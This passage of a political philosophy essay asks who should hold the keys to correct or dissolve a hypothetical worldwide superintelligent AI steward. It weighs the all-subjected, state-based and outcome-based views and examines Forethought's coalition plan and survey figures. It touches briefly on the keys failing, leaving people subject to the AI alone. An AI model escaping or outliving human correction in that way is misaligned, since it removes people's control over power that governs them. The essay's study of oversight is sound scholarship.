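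His critics have attacked different parts of this argument. Miller's *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) distinguishes coercion from prevention. Roughly, a gunman who makes you drive him to the airport coerces you by imposing his plan on you, while a locked door prevents you from doing one thing and leaves you to choose among your other options. Miller thinks border controls are like the door, so they may restrict freedom without entitling anyone to a vote. Wellman, in *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, examines the more basic assumption that political coercion is legitimate only if everyone coerced has democratic control over it. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that coercion requires democratic legitimation only from people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. Many would-be immigrants may not meet that condition, but nearly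 everyone under a planetary steward would, because they would have nowhere else to go.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination suggests a third answer. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree when someone else has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in their lives, whether or not that person uses it. His standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes only as long as the master lets him. The master's kindness does not remove the domination, but control over his power would. On this reading, people have standing because they live within reach of the steward's power, even if it has never given them an order.

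### Four stewards

The table shows whom each reading of "subject" would include under four different stewards, each with worldwide reach. The first makes laws on many subjects and enforces them. The second only blocks a short list of acts, such as making a dangerous pathogen. The third gives no commands but steers people with forecasts, advice and its choice of what to tell them. The fourth could intervene anywhere but never does.

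| Steward | Its rules bind | It coerces | It dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes and enforces law | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Blocks a short list of acts | Contested: everyone, or only people able to do the listed acts | Contested: everyone, only people who try, or nobody | Contested: everyone if someone can lengthen the list, otherwise few |
| Advises and steers | Nobody | Nobody | Contested: everyone who cannot check or ignore the advice |
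| Could intervene, never does | Nobody | Contested: nobody, unless fear of it counts as coercion | Everyone |

The all-subjected view is hardest to apply to a steward that blocks only a few acts. A ban on making a pathogen might bind only people with laboratories, or it might also bind a shepherd, who would break it if he got hold of a laboratory and made the pathogen. If the steward disabled the equipment without publishing a ban, there would be no rule to bind anyone. If Miller is right that prevention is not coercion, the steward would not be coercing even a biologist whose equipment stops working. Otherwise, it would be coercing the biologist and arguably everyone else it stands ready to stop.

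Whether this steward dominates people depends on how firmly the list is fixed. If it could only ever block five rare acts, it would have very little hold over ordinary life. But correction includes changing a steward's mandate, so if correction works, somebody can add a sixth act to the list. Even people who would never make a pathogen may therefore want to know who can change it.

The adviser binds and coerces nobody, although governments might turn its advice into law. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so a steward that shaped opinion by choosing what people learned could dominate them without giving orders. If it gave its reasons and people could check them against independent sources, they would have some control over its influence. This protection would weaken as people lost the ability to check those reasons, and a superintelligent adviser would often be right for reasons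 that few could follow.

The choice of reading matters most when the steward never intervenes. A laboratory director who drops a project for fear of the steward has perhaps been coerced. Most people would notice nothing, so the first two readings would give them no claim to correct a system that could take over their lives at any time. The domination reading includes them, which seems right, because the purpose of a key is to control what the steward can do.

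That reading does move the all-subjected view closer to Goodin's all-affected one, because both count what a power could do as well as what it does. They still differ over which possible effects count. If the steward might lower the price of wheat, a foreign farmer's interests are possibly affected, but lower prices alone don't give the steward power over her choices.

### The electorate that its defenders wanted

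Defenders of the all-subjected principle often recommend it as the realistic one. They hope it will pick out roughly the people who can vote now, without giving Dahl's Latin American friend a vote in Washington. Goodin and Arrhenius go through the possible meanings of "subject to the law" and argue that none of them gives this result.

They consider a Swedish law against running a betting website. If the law binds only people who run betting sites, most Swedes lose their vote on it. On the same reading, polluters would vote on pollution rules but the people who drink the water would not. So perhaps the law binds everyone conditionally, with a duty to obey if they ever run a betting site. But the law also applies only to people living in Sweden. If living in Sweden is likewise just a condition within a duty that everyone has, the law binds Australians too, and they get a vote on it.

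If the two conditions are read differently from each other, the law binds only people in Sweden but binds all of them, whether or not they are interested in betting. This combination comes closest to existing electorates. Goodin and Arrhenius object that its defenders have no independent reason to read the conditions differently, and chose the combination because it gives the result they want. The combination also fails for laws with no territorial limit. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 prohibits anyone anywhere from giving material support to terrorists, so everyone in the world would be entitled to vote on it.

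Miller has proposed that outsiders would have a claim to vote if a state applied all or a significant portion of its laws to them. But counting laws doesn't work, because a single act with ten clauses can impose the same duties as ten separate acts. If "significant" instead means important in a person's life, the test becomes how much the laws affect her. Goodin and Arrhenius suspect that being subject to a law is just one way of being affected, though perhaps a very special one.

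In *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, Andrić (2020) answers an earlier version of this objection, made by Goodin. Andrić says that a state that makes laws for everyone on earth governs foreigners without their participation, and that the principle correctly implies that this is wrong. The state can avoid having to give foreigners votes by not making such laws. Under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle it cannot, because the laws it *could* make also count.

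This is a good reply, and it is even better for a worldwide steward, which has universal jurisdiction by design. Most of Goodin and Arrhenius's examples show the principle departing from the electorates that states have now. A steward has no established electorate to depart from, and anyone who thinks that everyone it governs should have a say can readily accept a universal one. The problem with the polluters remains, though. If only the people a rule directly binds may vote on it, laboratory owners will decide whether the steward should keep inspecting laboratories.

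Andrić has a different counterexample. To save itself trouble, Lazyland passes a law making the traffic rules of another country, Bureaucracia, valid in Lazyland. Bureaucracia now proposes a highway speed limit that the Lazylanders hate. The new limit will legally bind them, but it seems absurd to give them a vote in Bureaucracia, which never tried to govern them. Andrić argues that a modified case, involving administrative help between countries, is a counterexample to the coercion reading too. When he defended the all-subjected principle two years later in Bowman's volume, he admitted that nobody had yet found a version that gives convincing answers in every case.

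The domination reading handles Lazyland well. Its people can repeal their law whenever they like, so Bureaucracia has no uncontrolled power over them. Similarly, a country outside a steward's mandate would not gain a right to help correct the steward by copying its rules, unless the country had to copy them because nobody would trade with it otherwise.

Goodin and Arrhenius point out that a government can go to war or leave a treaty without making a law, and that people surely ought to have democratic control over those decisions too. Dissolving a steward would be a similar decision. It would remove rules rather than add them, and the only people it directly commanded might be the engineers who had to carry it out. A principle that gives a say only to those subject to *this decision* would therefore exclude almost everyone from the most important decision about the steward. The all-subjected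 view has to include everyone subject to the steward's *power* and let them decide whether that power should continue. Andrić considers and rejects a version like this, which gives people a say in a state's decisions if they are normally subject to them, but a theory of correction and dissolution can hardly do without something similar.

### Subject to the steward or to the key-holders?

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) mentions Robodebt, an Australian scheme meant to detect mistaken social security payments. The government eventually had to rescind 400,000 debts that the scheme had wrongfully issued. The people who received those debts were subject to the Australian government, and it would be odd to call them subject to its software. One might conclude that people governed by a steward are really subject to whoever controls it.

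That would be too hasty, because a steward would make rulings that no official had thought of, on grounds that perhaps no official fully understood, and people would have to obey them long before any key-holder decided whether to object. But the key-holders also have power over everyone the steward governs. Under Forethought's plan, a Kenyan would live under whatever rules the AI applied, and the founding governments could change its fundamental aims without asking Kenya. In Beckman's terms, they would control the rules for making rules. On the domination reading, the Kenyan is subject to the key-holders even if they never act, just as she is subject to a steward that never intervenes.

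So she is subject to both the steward and the governments that could rewrite it, and one remedy may not be enough. If the steward consulted her carefully about every ruling, she would have some influence over it but none over those governments. A share in the keys would help with both, provided the keys work. If they don't, the key-holders only appear to have power, and everyone, including them, is subject to the steward alone.

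Spreading the keys more widely can make people more or less dominated, depending on what the keys do. If rewriting the steward's aims requires many governments to agree, each additional government whose consent is needed makes it harder for any group to use the steward against outsiders. But if each government can switch the steward off on its own, adding governments increases the number that can threaten outsiders with a shutdown. If any one of nine governments could stop the machines that maintain a delta's flood defences, each could threaten to let the delta flood, and giving a tenth government a switch would let it make the same threat. The people of the delta might be safer with fewer switches, or with a rule that essential services continue while the steward is suspended.

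### Before, outside and in one region

The two principles agree about most people under a worldwide steward, but there are cases where they give different answers.

The steward governs nobody until someone switches it on, but Goodin and Arrhenius read the all-subjected principle as including people who *would* be subject to a law if it passed. So everyone should have a say in creating a worldwide steward, which the all-affected principle also implies. The two principles give different answers if the founders propose a steward for only their own nine countries. Then only their people would be subject to it, although its effects on trade and weather might reach everyone. The all-subjected view would require a new vote from each population before the steward's rule expanded to include it. This is an attractive rule, but the founders might be able to extend the mandate without asking. In that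 case they would already have uncontrolled power over their neighbours, and arguably would have had it since they became able to build the system.

Suppose next that a treaty exempts an island of two million people from a steward that governs everyone else. The steward's rules don't bind the islanders and it doesn't coerce them, but its management of the atmosphere changes their rainfall. The all-affected principle gives them a claim to a say, but under the all-subjected principle their claim depends on whether the exemption is secure. If the key-holders could revoke it by a vote, the islanders would be in the position of the slave with the kind master. If nobody could revoke it without their consent, they would be free of the steward's rule, though it is hard to see how a small island could enforce a treaty against a superintelligence.

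If the exemption really is secure, a vote on whether to dissolve the steward would give the islanders a share in deciding how everyone else is governed, after they had chosen not to be governed that way themselves. That seems like too much power, yet it seems they should have some say over their own rainfall. Andrić could answer that the rainfall is like the smoke in his pollution case, and that the islanders need a right against harm more than a vote. But such a right would help only if they had somewhere to enforce it, and the steward's own courts would be a poor place to do so.

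The last case is a correction that concerns only one region. Suppose the steward rations water in a river basin where 40 million people live, and someone proposes changing the ration. If only the people bound by this rule get a say, the basin decides alone, and a city outside it that depends on its grain is excluded. If everyone subject to the steward gets a say, eight billion people vote and the basin has half a per cent of the votes. The all-affected principle does better here, because weighting votes by stake would include the city without overwhelming the basin, provided someone could measure the stakes.

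These cases suggest the two principles may suit different jobs. Subjection seems the better test of who belongs to the steward's demos, and so who should decide whether it continues to rule. Effects are more useful for deciding which part of that demos should handle a particular matter, and when outsiders need a hearing or a veto. This division avoids giving the islanders power over everyone else's government or the world power over one basin's water, though it would not satisfy someone who thinks being affected always entitles someone to a vote.

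### Erman and Furendal on global AI governance

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2024) ask a similar question about AI as it exists now. They assume that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks important properties that legitimacy requires. They also conclude that handing certain forms of decision-making to AI systems would make matters worse.

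In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) say that the development and use of AI should arguably be under democratic control because its arrival affects everyone. But they add that whether it should be depends on why we value democracy and what reasons there are to extend it to AI. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) warn that control by powerful states and corporations could worsen inequalities and entrench global hierarchies. They call for robust legal frameworks and for inclusive structures through which the people affected by AI can influence its regulation.

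Their language is closer to the all-affected principle, which makes sense for a technology that changes many people's lives but so far rules few of them. A steward would rule people, so those who value democracy as self-government would have a further reason to include everyone it governs. The worry about concentrated control also applies to a steward, and is much stronger when nine governments might hold every key to a power over the whole world. But Erman and Furendal may ask for too little in that setting. People can influence regulation through hearings and petitions, but the all-subjected view requires that they share in control. They would also need a binding charter, which would protect them only if the steward and the key-holders could be made to obey it.

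Their conclusion from 2024 also counts against the hope that widely shared keys would make any steward legitimate. If some decisions should never go to an AI system, giving everyone standing to correct the steward afterwards would not make it acceptable to have given it those decisions. For the decisions that an AI system may take, their chain of legitimacy would still have to connect the people it governs with the people who hold the keys. At the global level, such chains usually pass through governments. The inventory that Tallberg and colleagues use lists 154 AI governance initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021 and 166 by international organisations, most of which have governments as members.

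## The state-based view: peoples decide through their governments

On the state-based view, a farmer who objects to one of the steward's rulings should take her complaint to her own government. Governments hold the keys and vote on corrections, each for its own people. Defenders of this view can agree that states matter no more than persons, and that the farmer has as good a claim as anyone else to share in controlling the steward, but they deny that she should exercise it as one voter among eight billion. She already belongs to a people with courts, parties, newspapers and long practice in arguing about what to do together, and they think a say through that people is worth more to her than a vote in a world election.

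### Equality and solidarity within a state

Song, a political theorist at Berkeley, argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (2012) that democracy itself gives us reasons to let existing states decide. In Song's view, democracy is a set of values as well as a method of making decisions, so we can ask which boundaries would serve those values best. Song is replying to theorists who hold that democracy can't solve the boundary problem because it is only a method.

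The central value is political equality, which for Song is part of what democracy is. It requires equal rights, including freedom of religion and of speech on non-political matters, and equal opportunities to influence decisions. Those opportunities depend on money, access to information, and the time and motivation to take part. Solidarity, or mutual concern, helps bring this equality about. People who care about one another's interests will listen to their opponents and sometimes give way, expecting the same in return. The better-off among them will also pay for the medical care and housing that enable poorer people to take part in politics.

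Song thinks that the all-affected principle and the coercion-based version of the all-subjected principle make equality and solidarity harder to achieve. If each decision has its own electorate, the voters are strangers who disband after voting, and she expects them to spend most of their energy arguing about who should have had a vote. If the electorate is the whole world, each person has very little influence and knows less about the issues.

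Her complaint about shifting electorates is weak against a vote on dissolving the steward, because a worldwide steward would govern roughly the same people from year to year. It is stronger against stake-weighted votes on particular corrections, where a delta resident's vote would have one weight on flood defences and another on fisheries.

The evidence on size is weaker than Song needs. Turnout is highest in small countries such as Malta, but she reports that the real difference is between very small countries and all the others. This gives little reason to think that an electorate of eight billion would do much worse than India's. She also discusses a 2006 statistical study by Andrew Rose, in which larger countries scored somewhat better on a standard index of democracy. Song objects that the index is too crude because it counts Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than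 a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections. Her criticism of the index is fair, but it doesn't show that size harms democracy.

She is more convincing when she describes what states do. They define people's rights and enforce them. Their institutions last long enough for citizens to learn to trust one another. Their representatives know in advance whom they answer to, so a Peruvian delegate voting on the steward's future would know she was acting for Peruvians.

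Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, is sympathetic to Song's argument but thinks her reliance on solidarity makes it fragile, because solidarity is at best a means to democracy. He would rely instead on accountability, which requires officials to tell people what they do and to explain and justify it. He doubts that the world's citizens could hold a global government accountable in this way. A steward could send every citizen an explanation in their own language, but they would then be judging the steward by its own account. A government can hire engineers and inspectors to check that account, which a single voter can't do.

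Song also rejects a world state. Following Kant, she fears that it would become a tyranny, and that corruption in it would do more damage because it would have more force. It might also make the world's cultures uniform. These objections apply at least as much to a powerful steward as to a world electorate. Someone who accepts them could conclude that nobody should build a steward, or that one is tolerable only if its mandate is narrow and states control it. Song prefers that states accept a common authority over an agreed list of matters. She also suggests that states could limit by treaty what they do to one another's people, or give foreigners a voice short of an equal vote.

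### Miller against both principles

Miller, in his chapter of Bowman's volume, asks why having interests at stake should entitle anyone to take part in a decision. One possible answer is that taking part protects those interests, but Miller objects that it would bias decisions that ought to be impartial. Job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Employees of firms bidding for a government contract shouldn't help to award it either. Another possible answer is that people should be able to join in justifying any decision that affects them. Miller replies that they can usually demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration, in some cases after a hearing.

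The selection committee is a good comparison only if the key-holders are impartial. A government that wants the steward to send it more water is more like an applicant who sits on the committee. Due consideration from such a government may not be worth much, and the people downstream have a better case for a vote than applicants to a neutral committee do.

Miller finds the all-subjected principle more plausible, because living under a government's laws shapes people's lives and exposes them to domination. But he objects that it identifies who should have a say in a body that already has power over certain people and matters, without asking whether the body ought to have that power. He would mostly prefer that states stop making laws for people abroad and control cross-border crime by agreement with other states. For a steward, this is a reason to settle its mandate before deciding who should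 have a say in correcting it.

Miller himself proposes drawing boundaries where political equality and solidarity are likely to flourish. He takes equality to mean an equal opportunity to influence decisions. A single vote usually produces winners and losers, but over a long series of votes on different subjects, each member can expect to win fairly often. This works only if the membership is stable and the same majority doesn't win every time. He therefore wants each boundary to enclose people whose fundamental interests are interlinked. He thinks existing states often meet this condition, but he sees a democratic case for redrawing the border where one cultural group always outvotes another.

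This argument supports using a standing body to handle many corrections, rather than holding a series of one-off referendums. It doesn't by itself show that the body's members should be governments, because an elected world assembly could be just as stable. It also offers little reassurance to people who oppose dissolving the steward and lose the vote, because they can't expect to win a later one if the dissolution is permanent.

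Miller's remarks on solidarity are a stronger argument against a world assembly. Solidarity encourages people to comply with laws they voted against and discourages majorities from imposing policies that a minority couldn't reasonably accept. He adds that rules don't have to be democratically made to be legitimate, and that states can negotiate valuable international regulations that no electorate directly controls.

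### A fair association of democratic states

Song and Miller mainly explain why democracy should happen within states, but controlling a steward's keys would require states to decide together. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has a theory of how they could do so legitimately. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), he considers a process legitimate when it can give people a duty to comply with its decisions because of their source, whatever their content. Someone who promises to come to lunch takes on such a duty, since she had no duty to come before she promised. A state that signs a treaty takes on similar duties to the other parties.

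Christiano starts from persons, who all have a claim to an equal voice in the arrangements they live under. He gives states a central place because no other institution does nearly as much to make large-scale political power accountable to people. Individuals take part in making international law by helping to decide their state's negotiating position. Álvarez's *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation* describes this as a double aggregation of consent, in which authority passes from individuals to states and then from states to international organisations. Martí's *Symposium on Thomas Christiano’s Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order* calls the model a fair democratic association of states and considers it a very qualified statist view.

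The qualifications are demanding. Consenting states must be highly representative of their people, which for Christiano ideally means being reasonably democratic. Experts may help make international rules, as long as states constrain them to pursue the aims states have set. Negotiations must treat the parties as equals, which rules out force, fraud and pressure from large differences in wealth and military strength. States also aren't entirely free to refuse to cooperate, because Christiano thinks some aims are morally mandatory, including preventing environmental catastrophe, protecting people from widespread human rights violations and relieving severe poverty. States have a duty to attempt the cooperation these aims require, though they may disagree about how to achieve them.

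Forethought's plan would have trouble meeting the requirement of fair negotiation. A country that declined to buy in might still have its future shaped by an AI under nine other governments. A poor country that signed on those terms would have consented in law, but under pressure much like the hard bargaining that Christiano's theory condemns. The duty to cooperate, however, would limit a government's freedom to withdraw. If a steward really were preventing pandemics, a government couldn't leave simply because inspections were a nuisance, and would presumably have to offer another way of doing its part.

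Christiano defends state consent against proposals to let majorities of states bind the rest. For a steward, much depends on what states are consenting to. If every member must agree to any change in the steward's mandate, one government can keep a bad steward in place. If the steward needs each member's continuing consent, a government can at least end the steward's rule over its own territory. Continuing consent fits Christiano's reasoning better, because he values consent as protection for the interests of those who give it, and a people that could never withdraw would have that protection only when it signed. Rost's requirement that human institutions reauthorise the AI at intervals is a step towards continuing consent.

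Some critics think it is incoherent to combine voluntary agreement among states with equality among persons. Christiano (2016) replies that it isn't obvious why a small number of groups couldn't decide in an egalitarian way for the common good through voluntary agreement within limits.

### Sovereign equality

This view fits Article 2 of the United Nations Charter, which bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Nauru and India each have one vote in the General Assembly. The principle doesn't require equal votes in every body, since the Charter also gives five states a veto in the Security Council. But if it were applied to a steward's keys, it would be a strong objection to giving a state a smaller share because it was small or poor, and it would count heavily against the American majority in Forethought's weighted vote.

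The most attractive effect of the state-based view is that it protects small peoples from populous ones. Suppose a correction would save money by having the steward abandon the sea walls of several island nations. In a world election, the islanders would have only a tiny share of the votes. In an assembly of states, their governments would have several votes and could trade their support on other matters for help on this one. Stake-weighted voting might protect them too, but stakes are harder to measure than states are to count. Still, a few votes may not be enough. The islanders would be secure only if every correction needed the consent of the states it harmed, and that rule could also let one government block a correction that everyone else badly needed.

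Another advantage is that the representatives already exist. A world assembly would need an electoral roll, constituencies and people to count the votes, while foreign ministries could send delegates within weeks. If a delegate votes to keep a steward that is ruining her country's fisheries, people at home know whom to blame, and in a democracy they can vote her government out.

Governments would also have to do much of the work of correction, especially after a dissolution, and a government that had agreed to the dissolution would have committed itself to helping. This is a good reason to involve governments, but it is mostly about their power. A correction may fail without them, but they may still have to share the decision with others.

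### Two ways of moving the question

Theuns would give up looking for the ideal electorate. He points out that nobody ever founds a demos from scratch. People live under a government that gives them no say, they object to that wrong, and in time they win the vote. On this view, which he calls pluralist democracy, a franchise's legitimacy depends on how it compares with what it replaced, and progress means moving towards including everyone permanently subject to the polity's laws. Britain's Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave votes to men from 21 but to women only from 30. Theuns counts it as a major democratic advance, though he says it would be shocking for Parliament to pass the same measure today.

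On this account, people have no claim yet to a world vote about a steward, because one that doesn't exist has wronged nobody. Their claims are against the states that rule them now. But a steward that permanently governed everyone would be a polity with its own subjects, and the history Theuns describes would seem to begin again on a larger scale. His standard would support a say for all its subjects, but his doubts about accountability would count against a global democracy. Authorisation through states might let him reconcile the two.

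The comparative test also applies to the choice of the first key-holders. Forethought already defends its nine founders as better than no international check. Theuns could accept nine key-holders as an improvement on one, because more of the people subject to the AI would have a government that shares control of it. But by his reasoning about the Act of 1918, the same arrangement could be indefensible by its thirtieth year.

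Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, also denies that legitimacy requires a perfect electorate. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, he replies to Abizadeh that a state's democratic legitimacy depends only on its own citizens. This view is harder to apply to a steward, which would have no citizens unless everyone it governed counted as a citizen.

Macdonald's *Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’* begins instead with the power that people need to control. She thinks theorists have concentrated on the group that decides, the demos, and neglected what she calls public power, the institutional capacity to carry decisions out. She compares the two to a person's mind and body. An electorate with no effective institution can want clean rivers but be unable to clean them. A working democracy therefore needs a demos and a public power that fit each other.

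Macdonald doubts that a large demos could design such a power from nothing. Its members would have to diagnose a complicated problem, invent an institution that could solve it, and know how to establish it. Rousseau saw this difficulty and imagined a lawgiver of superior intelligence. If a superintelligence filled that role, it would be designing the institutions that were supposed to control it. Macdonald answers that people take over institutions that others built for different purposes. Her example, from the American philosopher John Dewey, is royal justice in twelfth-century England. Kings took cases from feudal and local courts to increase their own revenue and prestige, and the institutions they built later served the wider public.

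A steward could begin similarly, as the project of one company or a few governments, with everyone else later claiming a share in it. But English kings needed their subjects' taxes and soldiers, which gave the subjects something to bargain with. A steward might need very little from the people it governed, so they have a reason to secure keys before it takes power.

Macdonald herself favours many overlapping electorates, each formed around an institution with real power, including corporations and international organisations as well as states. She concedes that people might not know which institution to hold responsible for what, and that equal votes may not suit bodies whose decisions affect some people far more than others. Her conclusion depends on power being as scattered as it is today. If a steward held much of that power, applying her method would seem to mean forming a demos around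 the steward, and governments would have no automatic right to membership.

### A power over states and persons at once

Song and Miller wrote about states that govern their own territory, whereas a steward would govern both those states and the people in them. Song follows Max Weber in defining a state as an association with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence in enforcing its order. If a steward could rightfully shut a laboratory by force against a government's wishes, that government would have lost its monopoly. Song also calls it a historically contingent fact that states are the main protectors of people's rights. A steward that settled water disputes and enforced its own rulings would begin to change that fact, which would weaken one of her reasons for keeping the demos within the state.

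Miller's condition that people's fundamental interests should be connected comes from Christiano, who calls a society of this kind a common world. Holder (2011), in *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In*, says the idea is a key part of Christiano's explanation of why people should accept democratic decisions they disagree with. A steward might create a common world that included everyone, since one change to its aims could affect water, medicine and security in every country. The condition that now favours national electorates would then favour a global one. But living under the same steward wouldn't by itself make people care about each other, so the objection doesn't remove the support that solidarity gives to the state-based view.

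Defenders of the view can reply that an institution can exercise power directly over people who authorise it only indirectly. Claimants, for example, authorise a benefits agency through parliament. A steward could likewise give orders to a Kenyan farmer under a charter that Kenya's government had accepted and could help to amend or revoke. The farmer would have helped authorise the steward through her government, so Erman and Furendal's chain of legitimacy would be longer than usual but unbroken.

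This reply assumes that everyone the steward governs has a government with a share in the keys, and that people have an equal say in their government's position on the steward. It assumes that they can find out how their government voted and replace it if they disagree, and that one national vote can fairly represent citizens who disagree. It also assumes that governments stay free to oppose the steward even when they depend on it for water and for advice on how to vote.

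## The outcome-based view: authority for whoever will use it best

### No claim to a say as such

The all-affected, all-subjected and state-based views all assume that people have a claim to share in the power to correct the steward, though they disagree about how it should be shared. The outcome-based view rejects this assumption. A vote on dissolving the steward is a small amount of power over eight billion other people, and on this view nobody has a right to such power merely because the decision will affect her or because she lives under the steward's rules. The view would instead give the power to whoever is most likely to make good decisions, whether that is everyone, nine governments or a committee of engineers.

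Philosophers call the general position instrumentalism. Richard Arneson defends it in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), arguing that democracy is just only because, and only when, it produces more just results than the alternatives. An instrumentalist can still hold that everyone matters equally. When she judges how well the key-holders have done, she can count a farmer's lost crop for as much as anyone else's, but she denies that the farmer has a right to be a key-holder.

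In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues for epistocracy, or rule by people who know more. A defendant could rightly complain if jurors convicted him without listening to the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint against an ignorant or biased electorate. The remedies he considers include an exam for voters and extra votes for those who know more. The argument looks stronger for a steward than for a parliament, because a careless vote to suspend the steward could cause a river delta to flood.

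But if authority to correct the steward should go to whoever will use it best, the best candidate may be the steward itself. Rost describes a superintelligent ruler as the epistocratic argument carried to its logical extreme. An instrumentalist who still wants humans to hold this authority has to treat it as insurance, because nobody can be certain that a steward is as good as it appears. Using the authority well then means noticing when the steward has gone wrong, being willing to act, and not exploiting the authority for personal advantage. Subject expertise doesn't guarantee any of these, so a brilliant hydrologist might be bad at all three.

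### A coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* ranks the possible controllers of a first AGI project largely by the results they are likely to produce. A private company ranks low because corporate governance was not designed to handle political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board and become a dictator. A government would be better, and a coalition of democratic governments better still. Forethought also prefers this coalition to a global democracy. It holds this view weakly, and claims only that the chance of the project becoming a world government makes a coalition more desirable than it would otherwise be.

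*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) uses a simple model to explain the preference for several governments over one. In the model, the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to do it, the chance falls to 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four leaders.

Multiplying the chances assumes that leaders turn autocratic independently. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a common shock, such as a war or a wave of very persuasive propaganda, that would give every leader an 80 per cent chance of turning autocratic. Even if each leader's overall chance stays at 20 per cent, the chance that all four turn is about 4 per cent, roughly 26 times higher than if they were independent. A reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, raised a similar worry in reply to MacAskill and Hadshar: citizens might start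 to vote in national elections with the global project in mind, so that the coalition became a single polity with a single point of failure.

The model also gives less reason to exclude autocracies than one might expect, because the danger of including a dictator depends on the voting rule. If every member must agree before the project can turn autocratic, adding a dictator who is certain to agree doesn't change the risk, since everyone else must still agree. If a majority is enough, he gives the members who favor autocracy one more vote. However, a dictator with a veto could also block corrections that everyone else wanted.

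Forethought gives three arguments for stopping at a coalition. The least controversial is that global democracy is unlikely to be feasible, because the United States would have to give up a lot of power. Pushing hard for it might lead the American government to act alone, which could end in something like autocracy. An instrumentalist has to take this argument seriously because she compares arrangements that could come about. Its prediction of American behaviour is probably right.

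However, the prediction comes true only if the party that benefits from it makes it true. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he won't return this child unless the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. The advice may be good, but the kidnapper is in no position to offer it as a justification. Likewise, Forethought can advise Kenyans to accept a coalition because the alternative is worse, but an American negotiator can't cite American unwillingness as proof that Kenyans have no claim to a say. The argument doesn't make the coalition fair, but it does support living with one for now, which fits Forethought's wish for an interim arrangement.

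### Eight orders of magnitude

The second argument is that moving from a coalition to the whole world would gain very little. By Forethought's count, replacing a single ruler with a body that represents 100 million people gains eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion gains only one more. This holds for the eight countries that MacAskill and Hadshar think are most likely to join, which are the nine founders in Forethought's project plan without New Zealand. Those eight have about 750 million people, so including everyone would multiply the number of people represented by a little more than ten.

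MacAskill and Hadshar use the number of people represented as a rough measure of moral diversity. They want those in charge to hold a range of moral views because this allows compromise and makes it more likely that at least some of them are thoughtful. Counting in orders of magnitude makes sense here, since the ten-millionth Dutch citizen probably adds fewer new moral ideas than the tenth. But diversity also depends heavily on who the people are. None of the eight countries is in Africa or Latin America, and none has a Muslim or Hindu majority. A thousand people picked at random from the whole world might well hold a wider range of moral views than the coalition's population, which is nearly six orders of magnitude larger.

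Counting individual claims gives the opposite result. If everyone has a claim to a say, replacing one ruler with the coalition satisfies about 750 million claims, and including the rest of the world satisfies more than seven billion others. By this count, the step that Forethought considers small is almost ten times as large as the other. Instrumentalists don't recognise such claims, so Forethought isn't being inconsistent, but its argument has no force for people who do. The argument also justifies too much, because a club of countries with 75 million people could use it to exclude most of the present coalition, which is only one order of magnitude larger.

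Forethought adds that most beings with moral status are future people, animals and digital minds, and that neither arrangement would represent them. This is a fair reason not to expect too much of global democracy, but it does little to justify excluding people who can vote.

### The survey behind the 64 per cent

The third argument, which Forethought considers the most controversial, is that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of having a strong leader or the armed forces run their country, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

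The description matches an early 2023 survey of about 31,000 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Its questions covered two such systems, military rule and rule by a strong leader whom neither parliament nor the courts can obstruct. Pew counted people as supporting authoritarianism if they called at least one of the two a good way to govern their country. Support ranged from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India, with a median of 31 per cent across the 24 countries. That median happens to equal Forethought's figure for the likely members and is less than half its figure for the whole survey.

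The difference probably comes from weighting. Pew Research Center weights the answers within each country to represent its adults, then takes the median across countries, so Sweden counts as much as India. Forethought doesn't explain its 64 per cent, but weighting each country by population would give about that figure. India has nearly half the people in the 22 countries that MacAskill and Hadshar list for the survey (they leave out the United States and Australia). If they did weight by population, India accounts for about 40 of the 64 percentage points, and the figure without India would be about 46 per cent.

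Weighting by population is reasonable for judging what a world election would be like, because Indians would cast far more votes than Swedes. The median is a better guide to an assembly in which each state has one vote. So the survey gives more cause for concern about a world election than about an assembly of states, although it leaves out China and most other countries.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the questions were about people's own countries, not a world government, and people could approve of several systems at once. On the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports that majorities in every country called representative democracy a good system, with a median of 77 per cent. At least a third of Indians must therefore have approved of both representative democracy and an authoritarian alternative. When Pew asked an open-ended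 question about what would improve democracy in their country, very few people proposed replacing it with something undemocratic. The share was highest in Greece, Israel and Spain, at only 1 per cent.

Support for authoritarian systems also varies within countries. In Britain, Pew Research Center found that 47 per cent of people with below-median incomes supported such systems, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. If such support is a reason to exclude Indians from a world electorate, it is also some reason to exclude poorer Britons from the British one. Forethought does not propose this, but a consistent instrumentalist would have to explain why poorer Britons should keep their vote.

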